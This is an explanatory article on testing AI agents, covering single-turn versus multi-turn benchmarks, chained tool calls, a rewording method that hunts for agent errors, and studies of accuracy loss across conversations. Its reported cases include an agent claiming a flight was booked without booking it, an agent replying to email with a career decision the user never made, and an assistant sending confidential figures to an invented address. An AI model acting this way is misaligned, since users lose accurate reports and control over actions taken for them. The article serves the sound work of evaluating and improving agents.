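# Multi-turn clarification and chained tool calls: what single-turn tests of AI agents miss

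## What does a single-turn test of an agent leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out requests by calling software tools and can also message the person who made the request. Companies use agents to rebook flights, handle returns and manage payment accounts, and agents can also operate locks and other devices in the home. The simplest test of an agent is a single-turn test, in which a developer writes one complete request, the agent responds, and a program compares the agent's tool calls with an expected answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, describes such a test as a prompt, a response and grading logic.

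Users often leave out details that an agent needs, so the agent may have to ask for them. Its next action can depend on the user's answer and on what its tools have returned so far. A test that ends after one exchange covers little of this.

### Turns and steps

A tool call is one request from the agent to a software interface, or API, with a value for each of the interface's parameters. A call to a flight search, for instance, might include a departure airport, an arrival airport and a date. A step is one call and its result. A turn starts with a message from the user and includes everything the agent does until it next replies.

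Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, put these units into symbols. In turn $t$ the user sends a message $U_t$, the agent carries out a sequence $S_t$ of $K_t$ tool steps, and the agent then sends its reply $Y_t$. A run of $T$ turns leaves the record

$$\tau = (U_1, S_1, Y_1, \dots, U_T, S_T, Y_T),$$

which is the run's trajectory. A task is multi-turn if $T \geq 2$. A turn is multi-step if $K_t \geq 2$.

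Multi-turn conversation and chained tool calls can each occur without the other. An agent may make eight calls in answer to one message, or exchange several messages with a user before making its only call. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test built at Apple, classifies its scenarios by each property separately. It counts a scenario as multi-turn when the user's opening message is ambiguous or leaves something out, however many calls the task takes. Published turn counts need careful reading, because the same paper lists an average of two turns for a benchmark made of single requests, presumably counting the request and the reply.

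The user's intent is what the user wants done, including details the user has not yet stated. A grader is the rule, program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. Some graders inspect the trajectory and others inspect what the run left behind. The difference matters because an agent can report success without achieving it. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

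### Letting Tom in

Suppose a user tells an agent that controls a smart lock, "Let Tom in tomorrow." The lock's software has an AddGuest function, which registers a person and returns an identifier, and a GrantGuestAccess function, which takes the parameters guest_ids, permanent, start_time and end_time. Tom is not yet on the guest list, and the user has given no times.

This scenario is an illustration, not a reported experiment. Its two functions do come from an existing smart-lock toolkit, however, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, describe a close relative of it. They found that an agent running on the model GPT-4o-mini, when a user asked for guest access "tomorrow" and gave no hours, granted the whole day without asking. (Their method for finding such errors rewords a single request while keeping its intent the same.)

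In a better run, the agent might see that it has no start or end time and ask, "From when to when?" The user replies that Tom is coming to fix the boiler, ten to eleven in the morning. The agent calls AddGuest with Tom's name and gets back an identifier, say G-417. It then calls GrantGuestAccess with that identifier, permanent set to false, and the two times on tomorrow's date. This run has two turns, with both tool steps in the second, so in the notation above $T = 2$, $K_1 = 0$ and $K_2 = 2$. The second call also depends on the first, because it needs the identifier that AddGuest returns.

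### What the format takes for granted

A single-turn test with a fixed answer rests on three assumptions:

- The message contains the whole intent.
- Nothing the agent does changes the input.
- The developer can write down the correct calls in advance.

"Let Tom in tomorrow" breaks the assumption about the message because the user has an hour in mind that the message leaves out. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) surveyed the tool-use tests of the time and found that in all of them the human's opening instruction contained everything the agent needed. A developer could make the lock example fit this pattern by adding the times to the request, but then the agent would have nothing to find out. The developer could instead leave the request incomplete and count a clarifying question as the right response, as Feng and colleagues do for underspecified requests, which lack a detail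 the agent needs. This is an improvement because it catches the agent that grants access for the full day. But the test stops at the question, so an agent that asks for the times and then ignores the reply would pass.

Fixed input fails for a different reason, which is that the user sends a second message only in reply to the agent's question, and the content of that message depends on the question. If the agent asks "From when to when?", the user gives a start and an end time. If it asks "When is he coming?", the user may say only "ten", and the agent has to ask again to fill in end_time. Tool results also depend on what the agent did earlier. The agent has no identifier to use until it has called AddGuest, and if it registers the wrong name, every later step concerns the wrong guest. A test with one fixed input can't reproduce the way an early mistake changes the problem the agent faces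 later.

To write the calls down, the developer of a lock test would need to know the identifier G-417 before the run. Software that hands out predictable identifiers solves that problem, but the order of the calls can still vary. An agent could ask about the times before or after registering Tom, and the user would have no reason to prefer either order. Even tests with single instructions have this difficulty. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) judged it infeasible to fix one correct path for each instruction, because the live APIs changed over time and the number of valid paths had no limit. One common response is end-state grading, which judges a run by the final contents of the database, regardless of the path.

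### Three test formats

Developers can test more than one request in two broad ways, by showing the agent a conversation that someone has already had or by letting it have its own.

| Format | What the agent receives | What the grader judges | The lock example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | A single message, usually complete | The agent's calls or their result | "Let Tom in tomorrow from 10:00 to 11:00" |
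| Recorded history | A fixed conversation up to some point | The agent's next action | The times are already in the record, and the agent makes the next call |
| Interactive test | Messages and tool results that respond to its actions | The whole run or its final state | The agent has to obtain the times itself |

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on recorded conversations. Human writers, playing both the user and the agent, produced 109 conversations. The researchers then cut each conversation at every point where the recorded agent called a function, which gave 506 test items. For each item, the agent under test is given everything before the cut, and a program compares its calls with the recorded ones. The advantage of this design is that each item tests one decision, and an error in an early item cannot affect a later one.

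One of their conversations also shows the weakness of the format. The user, a personal assistant, wants to book a flight to Naples for their boss. The recorded agent asks for the departure city, the dates and the number of tickets, looks up "Naples", and offers two flights to Italy. The user then explains that the boss is going to Naples, Florida. A more careful agent might have asked which Naples before looking anything up, but the expected output at that point is an airport lookup. The question would be scored as an error because it matches no recorded call, and the record contains no answer to it.

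If the developer lets the agent carry on, feeding it the recorded user's messages one at a time, those messages may not fit what the agent says. Imagine a record of the lock example in which the first agent asked about times and the user replied "ten to eleven". A new agent finds two people called Tom on the guest list and asks which one the user means, but it receives the reply "ten to eleven". Its question stays unanswered, and the scores from there on measure a mismatch between two conversations as much as they measure the agent. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken dialogue, calls this conversation drift. To avoid it, the test freezes both sides of the history and scores only the model's response to the last message, so that every model faces an identical context. This makes the comparison of final responses fair and repeatable, but each model is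 judged on a conversation it did not conduct.

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the earlier conversation affects whether a model passes, though in open-domain chat without tool calls. They took pairs of models in which one passed a scenario and the other failed it when each talked to a responsive simulated user. They then gave one model the other's conversation, up to the last message, and scored only the final answer. Of the models that had failed, 62.5% passed after inheriting a successful conversation, and of those that had passed, 60.4% failed after inheriting an unsuccessful one. Replaying only the other model's user messages flipped 45.8% of the failures and 54.2% of the passes. When a model reused one of its own earlier conversations, no verdict flipped with the full history and 3.6% flipped with the user messages alone, so chance variation between runs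 explains very little of the effect.

These percentages come from pairs that the researchers picked because the two models disagreed, and they would be lower across all scenarios. On a matched set of 200 cases, the average pass rates were close, at 32.5% with a frozen history, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% with the responsive user. Many of the individual verdicts still depended on whose conversation the model had inherited, so a developer who saw only the averages could easily conclude, wrongly, that the formats were interchangeable. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of memory over long conversations, similarly found that recorded conversations were a usable proxy for comparing language models, with exceptions, but could mislead developers choosing settings for an agent's memory.

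An interactive test removes the inherited conversation. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the agent either calls a tool or sends a message at each step, and after a message a simulated user takes the next turn. A single-turn test is the special case in which one request is enough. What the simulated user can see matters. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, the simulated user sees only the replies a real customer would see, not the agent's reasoning, its tool calls or the contents of the database. In the lock example, if AddGuest fails and the agent doesn't say so, the user can't know that Tom will be locked out.

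Interactive tests have problems of their own. The simulated user can make mistakes, which Alkhouli and colleagues give as a reason for not using one. The tools also have to work, or at least behave as if they did. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, an interactive test whose developers spent 14 months writing about 60,000 lines of code for the engine and 40,000 for the benchmark, along with some 1,800 unit tests.

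### What one request is still good for

By comparison, a single-turn test takes few resources to run. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used benchmark, checks a call by parsing it into a syntax tree and comparing the function name, parameter names and values with a reference. The function does not have to run, and the method extends easily to thousands of functions. Anthropic describes graders written as ordinary code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern.

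Ease of debugging is perhaps the most underrated of these. In another of the lock cases from Feng and colleagues, the user asks for one hour of access for Tom, starting at 10:00 the next morning. The request includes all the information the agent needs, but the agent grants access for 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist. One request was enough to expose the error, and the cause is almost certainly the agent's handling of dates. If the same wrong date had appeared at the end of a six-message conversation, the developer would first have to rule out a badly worded question, a confused reply from the simulated user and a faulty tool result.

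A single-turn failure is informative, because an agent that mishandles a time stated outright will probably also mishandle one it had to ask for. A pass is much weaker evidence that the agent can handle a conversation. *BFCL* reported that leading models excelled at single-turn calls, while memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long tasks remained open problems.

### From instructions to conversations

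Researchers addressed these problems in tool-use tests in stages. In 2023 Qin and colleagues built ToolBench from 16,464 web APIs. They had ChatGPT write instructions for sampled groups of APIs and then search for a chain of calls that would satisfy each instruction. The tasks could take many steps, but the user spoke only once. Research on dialogue systems already had datasets of conversations, but many were static recordings. In 2024 Yao and colleagues combined the two lines of work. A language model played an airline or retail customer, the agent worked on a live database, and the grader checked the database at the end. Within months, Lu and colleagues published a test with tools that depend on the state of a phone, such as whether it has a cellular connection. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) used the ToolBench catalogue to write 2,620 problems that all open with an incomplete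 request. In one of them, the user has heard that a big game is coming up and wants to know when. The agent has 48 API endpoints to choose from and must first find out that the user means a Lakers basketball game.

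## How is intent consistency checked on a single request?

Feng and colleagues found the two lock errors described above, access for a whole day and access on 29 February 2022, with a method that generates tests automatically. They first called it IntenTest, then renamed it *TAI3* for the final version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The method starts from a plain request, rewords it without changing what the user wants, and looks for a wording that makes the agent go wrong.

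Software engineers call this kind of test metamorphic. As *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a metamorphic test needs only a rule for how the outputs for related inputs should compare, whereas an ordinary test needs the correct output for every input. In self-driving software, for example, a change in the surroundings that doesn't affect the road should not change the steering. For an agent, the rule is that two wordings of the same request should lead to the same action.

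Write $u$ for the original request, $I(u)$ for the intent it expresses and $\pi(u)$ for the trajectory the agent produces in response. The test searches for a reworded request $u'$ such that

$$I(u') = I(u) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(u') \neq \pi(u).$$

The request "Give Tom access from 10:00 to 11:00 on 12 March" can be reworded as "Tom's doing the boiler on 12 March, he'll need an hour from ten in the morning." Both specify the same guest, start time and end time. If the agent grants one hour for the original and the whole day for the rewording, the tester has probably found an error, because the agent's behaviour changed when the intent did not.

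### From a parameter to a request

People can phrase requests to an agent in more ways than a tester can try. Feng and colleagues choose among them using equivalence-class partitioning, a method from older software testing. The tester divides the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then tries one example from each.

Here a language model divides the possible inputs for each parameter into classes of three kinds. A valid class contains values that the interface accepts, an invalid class contains values it rejects, and an underspecified class covers requests in which the value is missing or too vague to use. For each class, the model writes a short description, an example and a pattern that a program can match. If a parameter is optional, the model leaves out the underspecified class, because omitting the value isn't an error.

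For PayBill, a function in a banking toolkit, some of the classes look like this:

| Parameter | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| payee_id | P-123456 | p-123456 (lower case); P-123 (too short) | Missing |
| payment_date | 2025-06-15; 29 February in a leap year | 2025-02-30; 06/15/2025 | Missing |
| amount | A positive whole number; a positive amount with two decimals | Zero; a negative number | Missing |

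PayBill's five parameters produce 25 classes in all. The lock's GrantGuestAccess has four parameters and 19 classes: six valid, nine invalid and four underspecified.

One entry in the table shows a difficulty with applying the technique to agents. The interface rejects 06/15/2025 because it expects another format, but the date is real and a competent agent would convert it. The classes describe what the software accepts, and people don't use the software's formats when they talk to an agent. The class containing 30 February still applies to ordinary speech, because that date doesn't exist in any format.

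For each class, the method then generates a seed request, a plain request whose target parameter falls in that class. The agent should make the call with the given value if it is valid, report the problem if it is invalid, and ask for clarification if the request is underspecified.

The lock error with the impossible date followed a valid request, and the one that gave a full day of access followed an underspecified request. An invalid request would be one that asks for Tom's access to begin on 30 February. If the agent substituted 28 February or 1 March without telling the user, the user would have no chance to correct the mistake, and Tom might find the door locked when he arrived.

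The three errors would also do different amounts of harm. A lock would probably reject 29 February 2022, and the user would find out, but it would accept access for a whole day without giving an error.

### Rewording, ranking and remembering

A second prompt has a language model reword a seed into harder versions. The model receives the seed, the function, a description of the target parameter and the value that the agent should end up with. It must make the request more confusing for the agent without changing the intended value or any other detail. The result should still sound like an everyday task, and a human should be able to recover the true intent "after careful reasoning". If the agent handles a rewording correctly, the model is then prompted to work out why and improve on the rewording. A model also checks that each reworded request still expresses the original intent.

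The method tests the agent on only some of the reworded requests because running the agent uses the most resources. In the ranking experiment, the rewording model wrote 15 versions of a request, and a small language model, phi4-mini, picked the five most likely to cause an error.

The basis for such a ranking is a log-likelihood, which measures how strongly a model expects a given piece of text. In its simplest form, let $v$ be the correct parameter value, made up of the tokens (words or fragments of words) $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Its log-likelihood given the reworded request is

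$$\ell(v \mid u') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(v_i \mid u', v_1, \dots, v_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the small model assigns to each token after reading the request and the earlier tokens. A score near zero means that the wording leads the model straight to the correct value. A strongly negative score means that the correct value would surprise it, and the tester would try that wording early.

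The small model stands in for the agent, so the ranking can only help if both make errors on similar wordings. The results suggest that they do to some extent. Feng and colleagues compared the five candidates chosen by ranking with five picked at random and with the last five from 15 rounds of self-reflection. The ranked candidates exposed errors in more classes than either of the other sets.

When a rewording succeeds, the method stores the trick behind it as one general sentence, if another model judges the trick new. For later requests, it looks up tricks that worked on the same type of data and the same kind of class, and gives the three most relevant to the rewording model. One trick from the healthcare tests replaces a calendar date with a relative one. A trick from the smart home tests uses an unusual name for the living room so that the agent may pick the wrong device.

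Tricks learned in one domain often worked in another, so some can be reused for a new toolkit. They worked less well across data types, as one would expect, because a way of obscuring a date is little use on a list of email recipients. The exception was tricks learned on yes-or-no parameters, which worked even better on parameters with a fixed set of options than the tricks learned on those parameters did.

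### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 APIs with 233 parameters, from toolkits for finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. Their main measure is the error-exposing success rate, the share of classes in which the method finds at least one agent error within a fixed number of attempts, here five. The baseline also rewords requests and reflects on its failures, but it has no ranking and no memory of earlier tricks.

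The full method beat this baseline in all 45 combinations of three models, five domains and three kinds of class. Its rates ranged from 45.5% to 85.4%, and its lead from 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points. The consistency across all 45 combinations is better evidence than any individual gap, which should be treated with some caution. Most of the finance percentages are exact fractions of 41, which suggests that each figure is based on about 41 classes, so a single class would shift the result by more than two points.

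The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The average error-exposing rates, in percent, were:

| Version | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Baseline with ranking | 60.8 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Baseline with memory | 58.3 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| Full method | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.3 |

Ranking and memory together add a useful 5.7 to 7.9 points, but the baseline, which only rewords a request several times and checks the results, already exposes an error in more than half of the classes. A team with little time could use the baseline alone and still get most of the method's benefit.

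The 63.5% is the share of classes in which at least one of five attempts exposed an error, not the rate at which these agents fail. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of exposing an error, five attempts would expose at least one in about 63% of classes, since $1 - 0.82^5 \approx 0.63$. Even that 18% would apply only to wordings the method picked because they looked likely to cause trouble.

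The models behind the agents are also old. The main results concern Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a further comparison included stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Developers have released several generations since, so the percentages are very weak evidence of how an agent deployed today would perform. A more durable finding is that weak models could write tests that exposed errors in stronger ones. Llama-3.1-8B was a slightly better tester on average than larger models when only the top-ranked rewording was allowed, though GPT-4o-mini was the best with five rewordings.

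### How much older benchmarks had covered

The classes can also show what an existing benchmark leaves out. Feng and colleagues looked at nine agent benchmarks and kept the two that related to user intent, Agent-SafetyBench and ToolEmu. They had GPT-4o translate each test instruction into parameter values and sort the values into classes, then counted how many classes had at least one test.

Coverage was poor and depended little on the number of tests. Agent-SafetyBench had 60 test cases for a function that sends email, but they covered only 11.1% of the valid classes and 6.7% of the invalid ones. For a function that locates a search box, 100 cases covered one of three valid classes and no invalid ones. Of the 12 Agent-SafetyBench functions in the full comparison, only four had a test with an invalid value, and only two had an underspecified request.

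ToolEmu, by contrast, had an underspecified request for 11 of its 12 functions and no invalid value for any of them. Its four cases for GrantGuestAccess covered all four underspecified classes but only one of the six valid ones, so an agent could pass them without showing that it handles clear requests properly.

These figures somewhat favour the method because they use its own classes as the standard. Agent-SafetyBench tests whether agents behave safely, so its developers had no reason to try a payee number with a lower-case letter. The lack of invalid values in ToolEmu is harder to justify, since users do mistype dates and account numbers, and an agent that handles money should notice.

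### Different behaviour is not always an error

Agents often have more than one good way to do a job, but the formal test flags any change in the trajectory as suspicious. In one example from *Forethought* (2026), a user asks for a tweet that names two files and carries a certain hashtag. The agent first checks whether the user is logged in, which changes nothing, and then posts the correct tweet. A grader that compares the calls with a reference marks the run as divergent. In another example, the agent loses credit because it finds a support ticket by listing all of the user's tickets instead of fetching it by number.

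Read literally, the condition $\pi(u') \neq \pi(u)$ would produce the same false alarms. Comparing only the target parameter with its intended value avoids many of them, which is possible here because the rewording model has that value from the start. An extra login check then doesn't trigger a false alarm. The tester still has to decide whether a contact's name and that contact's email address count as the same recipient.

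Agents also vary from one run to the next on identical input. If an agent grants the wrong hour once in ten runs of the plain seed, at least one of five rewordings will produce a wrong grant in about 41% of such classes, even if the new wording has no effect. The agent is still at fault in those runs, but the rewording isn't the cause. To separate the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation, a tester also has to run the unchanged seed several times.

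### Has the intent really stayed the same?

The method depends on $I(u') = I(u)$, and a language model has to judge whether this holds. The problem is well known in metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models, warns that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. It adds that deciding whether two outputs match often requires judging their meaning, so the tool that judges them becomes part of the test and can also be wrong.

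Searching for failures makes this worse. A rewording that accidentally changes the intent is very likely to change the agent's behaviour, so a search that rewards changed behaviour will tend to find such rewordings. Suppose the checking model lets through one altered request in 20, and the agent correctly follows the altered wording each time. With five attempts per class, a perfect agent would appear to fail in about 23% of classes.

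A related experiment gives some idea of how large this effect can be, though it concerns simulated users in conversations rather than single requests. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a search for user personas that cause agents to fail, with checks meant to keep the task intact. With those checks, the simulated user made a serious mistake in at most 2.5% of the failed runs, compared with up to 21.4% for other ways of producing user behaviour. A similar audit of failed runs would be worth doing for any method that searches for difficult wordings.

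Two requests can also express the same intent but require different responses from the agent. A user who says "Let Tom in tomorrow" may want exactly the same thing as one who says "Let Tom in tomorrow from ten to eleven", but the agent should ask the first user what time and make a tool call for the second. A fair rewording therefore has to preserve the information the user gave as well as what the user wants.

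*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, applies a stricter rule. Its judge accepts a paraphrase only if a competent robot would have to do exactly the same thing in every situation. It rejects any paraphrase that settles an ambiguity in the original or introduces a new one.

Some of the rewordings that Feng and colleagues list may not pass that rule. One replaces a specific travel class with vague words that suggest more comfort. If "Book me a business-class seat" becomes "Book me something more comfortable than usual", the user might mean premium economy, business or first. The agent would be right to ask which, but a test that still expects a business-class booking would mark the question as a failure. Another rewording describes a task as "important" and "urgent" where the software needs a particular priority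 level. Such rewordings turn a valid request into an underspecified one, so the expected behaviour should change too.

Even people can disagree about the intent of a short request. Feng and colleagues tried some reworded tasks by hand on Self-Operating Computer, an open-source agent that works through the screen. When asked to reply to the latest unread emails, the agent answered the email that was already open and told the sender that the user had decided to stay with the company. The agent was clearly wrong to make a career decision for the user, but it is much less clear whether it should have answered that email. The researchers describe the user as wanting replies to start with the open email, yet they count replying to it as part of the mistake.

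There is no such doubt in their other case. A user asked Proxy AI, a commercial email assistant, to find the company's third-quarter financial projections and send them to Sarah in reply to her request, with a note that they were confidential. The request had come from Sarah Jones, but the agent started a new message and sent the figures to an invented address for a Sarah Johnson.

### How often would a user write this?

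Feng and colleagues measured the perplexity of the reworded requests to show that they sounded natural. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The rewordings scored close to the plain seeds and far below the prompts attackers use to get around a model's safety training. This shows that the requests are fluent English, but not that users often write them, which a developer would want to know when deciding what to fix first.

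According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), a tester needs evidence that a rewording preserves what the user needs, and separate evidence of how often real users phrase the need that way. Records of how people edit their own requests can help with both, but a score for similarity of meaning establishes neither. If the frequencies are uncertain, the paper suggests reporting the lowest reliability across a justified range of frequencies.

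Suppose a lock agent succeeds on 99% of requests with a calendar date and 80% of requests with a relative date such as "a week on Friday". If between 10% and 40% of users give relative dates, overall success is between 91.4% and 97.1%, and the cautious choice is to report the lower figure. An error-exposing rate can't be used to calculate this range because it leaves out how common each wording is. It is better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often customers will meet them.

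### One request, one parameter

Testing valid and underspecified requests side by side catches both agents that guess missing details and agents that ask unnecessary questions. An agent that always asked a question would do perfectly on the underspecified classes but fail the valid ones, where the user has already given every detail.

The test still ends when the agent asks a question, because the function $\pi(u)$ takes one request as input and cannot also take the user's answer. Testing what happens next would require a user who can respond and tools that then carry out the action, as in *Drift-Bench* (2026). It would also require a definition of intent that remains valid while the user is still adding details.

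Each class also covers only one parameter, but some mistakes involve two. A start time of 11:00 and an end time of 10:00 are each valid, but they contradict each other if both are on the same morning. So does permanent access with an end time. With five classes for each of four parameters, a tester needs 20 seeds to cover the classes one at a time and 625 to cover every combination. Adding classes only for the few pairs of parameters that depend on each other, such as the start and end of a period, would take fewer seeds than testing every combination.

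Some values never appear in the request, such as the guest identifier that AddGuest returns. The lock has four parameters and four underspecified classes, which suggests that the scheme treats a missing identifier much like a missing time, although the agent should ask the user only for the time. Rewording the request can't test whether the agent copies the identifier correctly, which would require a check along the whole chain of calls.

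Feng and colleagues acknowledge a more practical limitation, which is that the method requires access to the agent's tool calls. Many commercial agents show the user only a final message or a finished web page. A tester outside the company might read "Tom now has access tomorrow" and be unable to tell whether the lock will open for an hour or the whole day.

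## How much does performance fall when a task is spread over several messages?

A user can type "Let Tom in tomorrow from ten to eleven" in one message, or spread the same request over three messages by typing "Let Tom in," then "tomorrow," then "ten to eleven." If a researcher keeps the task and the grader fixed and changes only how the request is split, any difference in the scores comes from the split.

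Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing single-turn tests in six areas: Python programming, database queries, API calls, school math, describing tables and summarizing documents. In the API task, called Actions, the model reads a list of available functions and writes the calls needed to fulfill requests from *BFCL*. This task is the closest of the six to an agent's work.

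### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The researchers cut each instruction into short pieces called shards, the first of which always gives the overall goal. In one math problem, the task is to work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards add the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time.

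A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It holds all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. Whenever the tested model offers a full answer, a grader scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. The tested model can therefore get several attempts, which should work in its favor. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found that simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

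Splitting an instruction into shards also rewords it, and the new wording could be harder to understand. To check for this, the researchers put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list. Compared with their scores on the original instructions, models kept 95.1% with the list but lost an average of 39% when they received one shard per turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct API calls for 97.8% of the original instructions and 98.1% of the lists, but only 36.3% of the conversations.

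In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when an instruction was split over just two messages, and splitting it more finely made little further difference.

A study that doesn't use the list as a control can reach the wrong conclusion. In *SCB* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, GPT-4o Realtime answered 70.0% of questions correctly in their original form, 81.6% when they were given as a list and 76.6% when they were spread over a conversation. Comparing the conversations only with the original questions would suggest that conversation helps, although accuracy was 5 points lower than with the list.

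Rewording matters more when a search tool has to process the user's words. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran the same three versions on systems that look up documents before answering. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. With BM25, a keyword search method, rewording alone lowered F1 by 11.7 points. Scores recovered by 5.2 points when the pieces came one at a time, probably because the systems searched again at every turn. With HippoRAG, which first uses a language model to pick out the names in a query, rewording lowered F1 by only 1.4 points, but spreading the task over several messages lowered it by another 3.4. An agent that passes a user's phrases straight to a search tool could therefore do worse because of rewording, even if its language model handles conversation well.

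### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each format, which let them ask whether a lower average meant that models could no longer do a task or that they did it less consistently. If $S$ is the set of scores from repeated runs of one instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

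Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When the original instructions were spread over a conversation, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

On four of the six tasks, high aptitude means only that the model succeeds now and then, because each run scores either 0 or 100. With a standard percentile calculation, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that succeeds in eight. High aptitude therefore doesn't show that the models were nearly as capable in conversation. The experiment does establish that few tasks became impossible, so a developer who runs each conversation once can't distinguish a task that always fails from one that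 fails half the time.

Reducing the randomness of the model's output didn't make it reliable in conversation. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on the original instructions dropped from 17.8 to 2.8, but in conversation it stayed around 30. A slightly different early reply can change the rest of the conversation, so small variations have more chances to affect the result.

All 15 models in this experiment are now superseded. The strongest included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

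### When the user changes the request

The simulated user in that experiment only adds details. Real users also change them, and a changed request normally needs a new correct answer. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) avoided writing new answers by ending every conversation with the user wanting exactly what the original single-turn task asked for, so the original grader still applies to the final answer. A language model invents the material for the earlier turns.

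They describe the user's intent at turn $t$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_t = (f_t,\; \mathcal{C}_t,\; \mathcal{C}_t^{\text{rev}},\; y_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the task the user wants done, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of details it depends on, $\mathcal{C}_t^{\text{rev}}$ contains the details the user has revealed so far, and $y_t$ is the correct answer. The intent, or the agent's knowledge of it, can change in three ways:

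- In a reveal, the user states a detail that was part of the intent all along, such as "ten to eleven."
- In a revision, the user replaces one value with another. The framework plants a wrong value early on, such as nine o'clock, and the user later corrects it to ten.
- In a switch, the user moves to a different task that shares some details, for instance from asking who has access tomorrow to granting Tom access.

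The main experiment used each type of change twice, which made conversations of up to seven turns. GPT 5.5 achieved the following accuracies, in percent:

| Conversation | Math | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
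| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Switching tasks lowered performance the most in math and database queries. In web research, GPT 5.5's performance fell far more when clues arrived late, perhaps because it had already used up its effort searching with too few of them. The software column covers only 50 problems, so the apparent gain from revisions is only two problems.

All nine models lost between 16% and 23% of their single-turn accuracy in math when the conversation contained two of each change. The losses varied much more on other tasks. On database queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 4% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 30%. In web research, the losses ranged from 5.5% for Kimi K2.6 to 71% for Mistral Large 3.

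In software repair, the scores of GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero, but this is weak evidence about how well the models understood the task, because several agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn exploring the code. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached it more readily. With the higher limit, DeepSeek V3.2's performance did not fall.

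The researchers also tested whether longer conversations are harder when the user changes nothing in the added turns. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on four-turn math conversations with one change of each type. Adding three turns in which the user merely repeated something left the score at 87.5%, while adding three turns with further changes lowered it to 82.0%. This suggests that the drop comes from the changes rather than the extra turns.

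GPT 5.1 also checked the generated conversations, for example to confirm that details invented for an earlier task didn't change the answer to the last one. Some ambiguous conversations may remain, particularly those with switches, where a careful person might also be unsure which earlier details still applied.

### Why do models get lost?

Laban and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' habits in their conversations of offering complete answers too early, guessing the missing details, and then building on their own wrong answers. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) see early guessing as a reasonable result of training models to be helpful. They attribute the drop to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands. The user speaks in fragments, and the model interprets them as an average user would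 have meant them. It may, for example, take a new detail as approval of its previous answer.

They express this by splitting the probability of a response $R$, given the conversation so far $C_t$, into two factors:

$$P(R \mid C_t) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C_t).$$

The first factor is the model's ability to do the task once it knows the intent $I$, and the second is its ability to infer that intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second gets worse in conversation, and that neither larger models nor better training alone can fix it.

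Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and writes one complete request for the assistant to carry out. It follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single-turn versions of the same tasks, using five tasks per area. The average scores over four areas, in percent, were:

| Model | Complete request | Conversation | Conversation with mediator |
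|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
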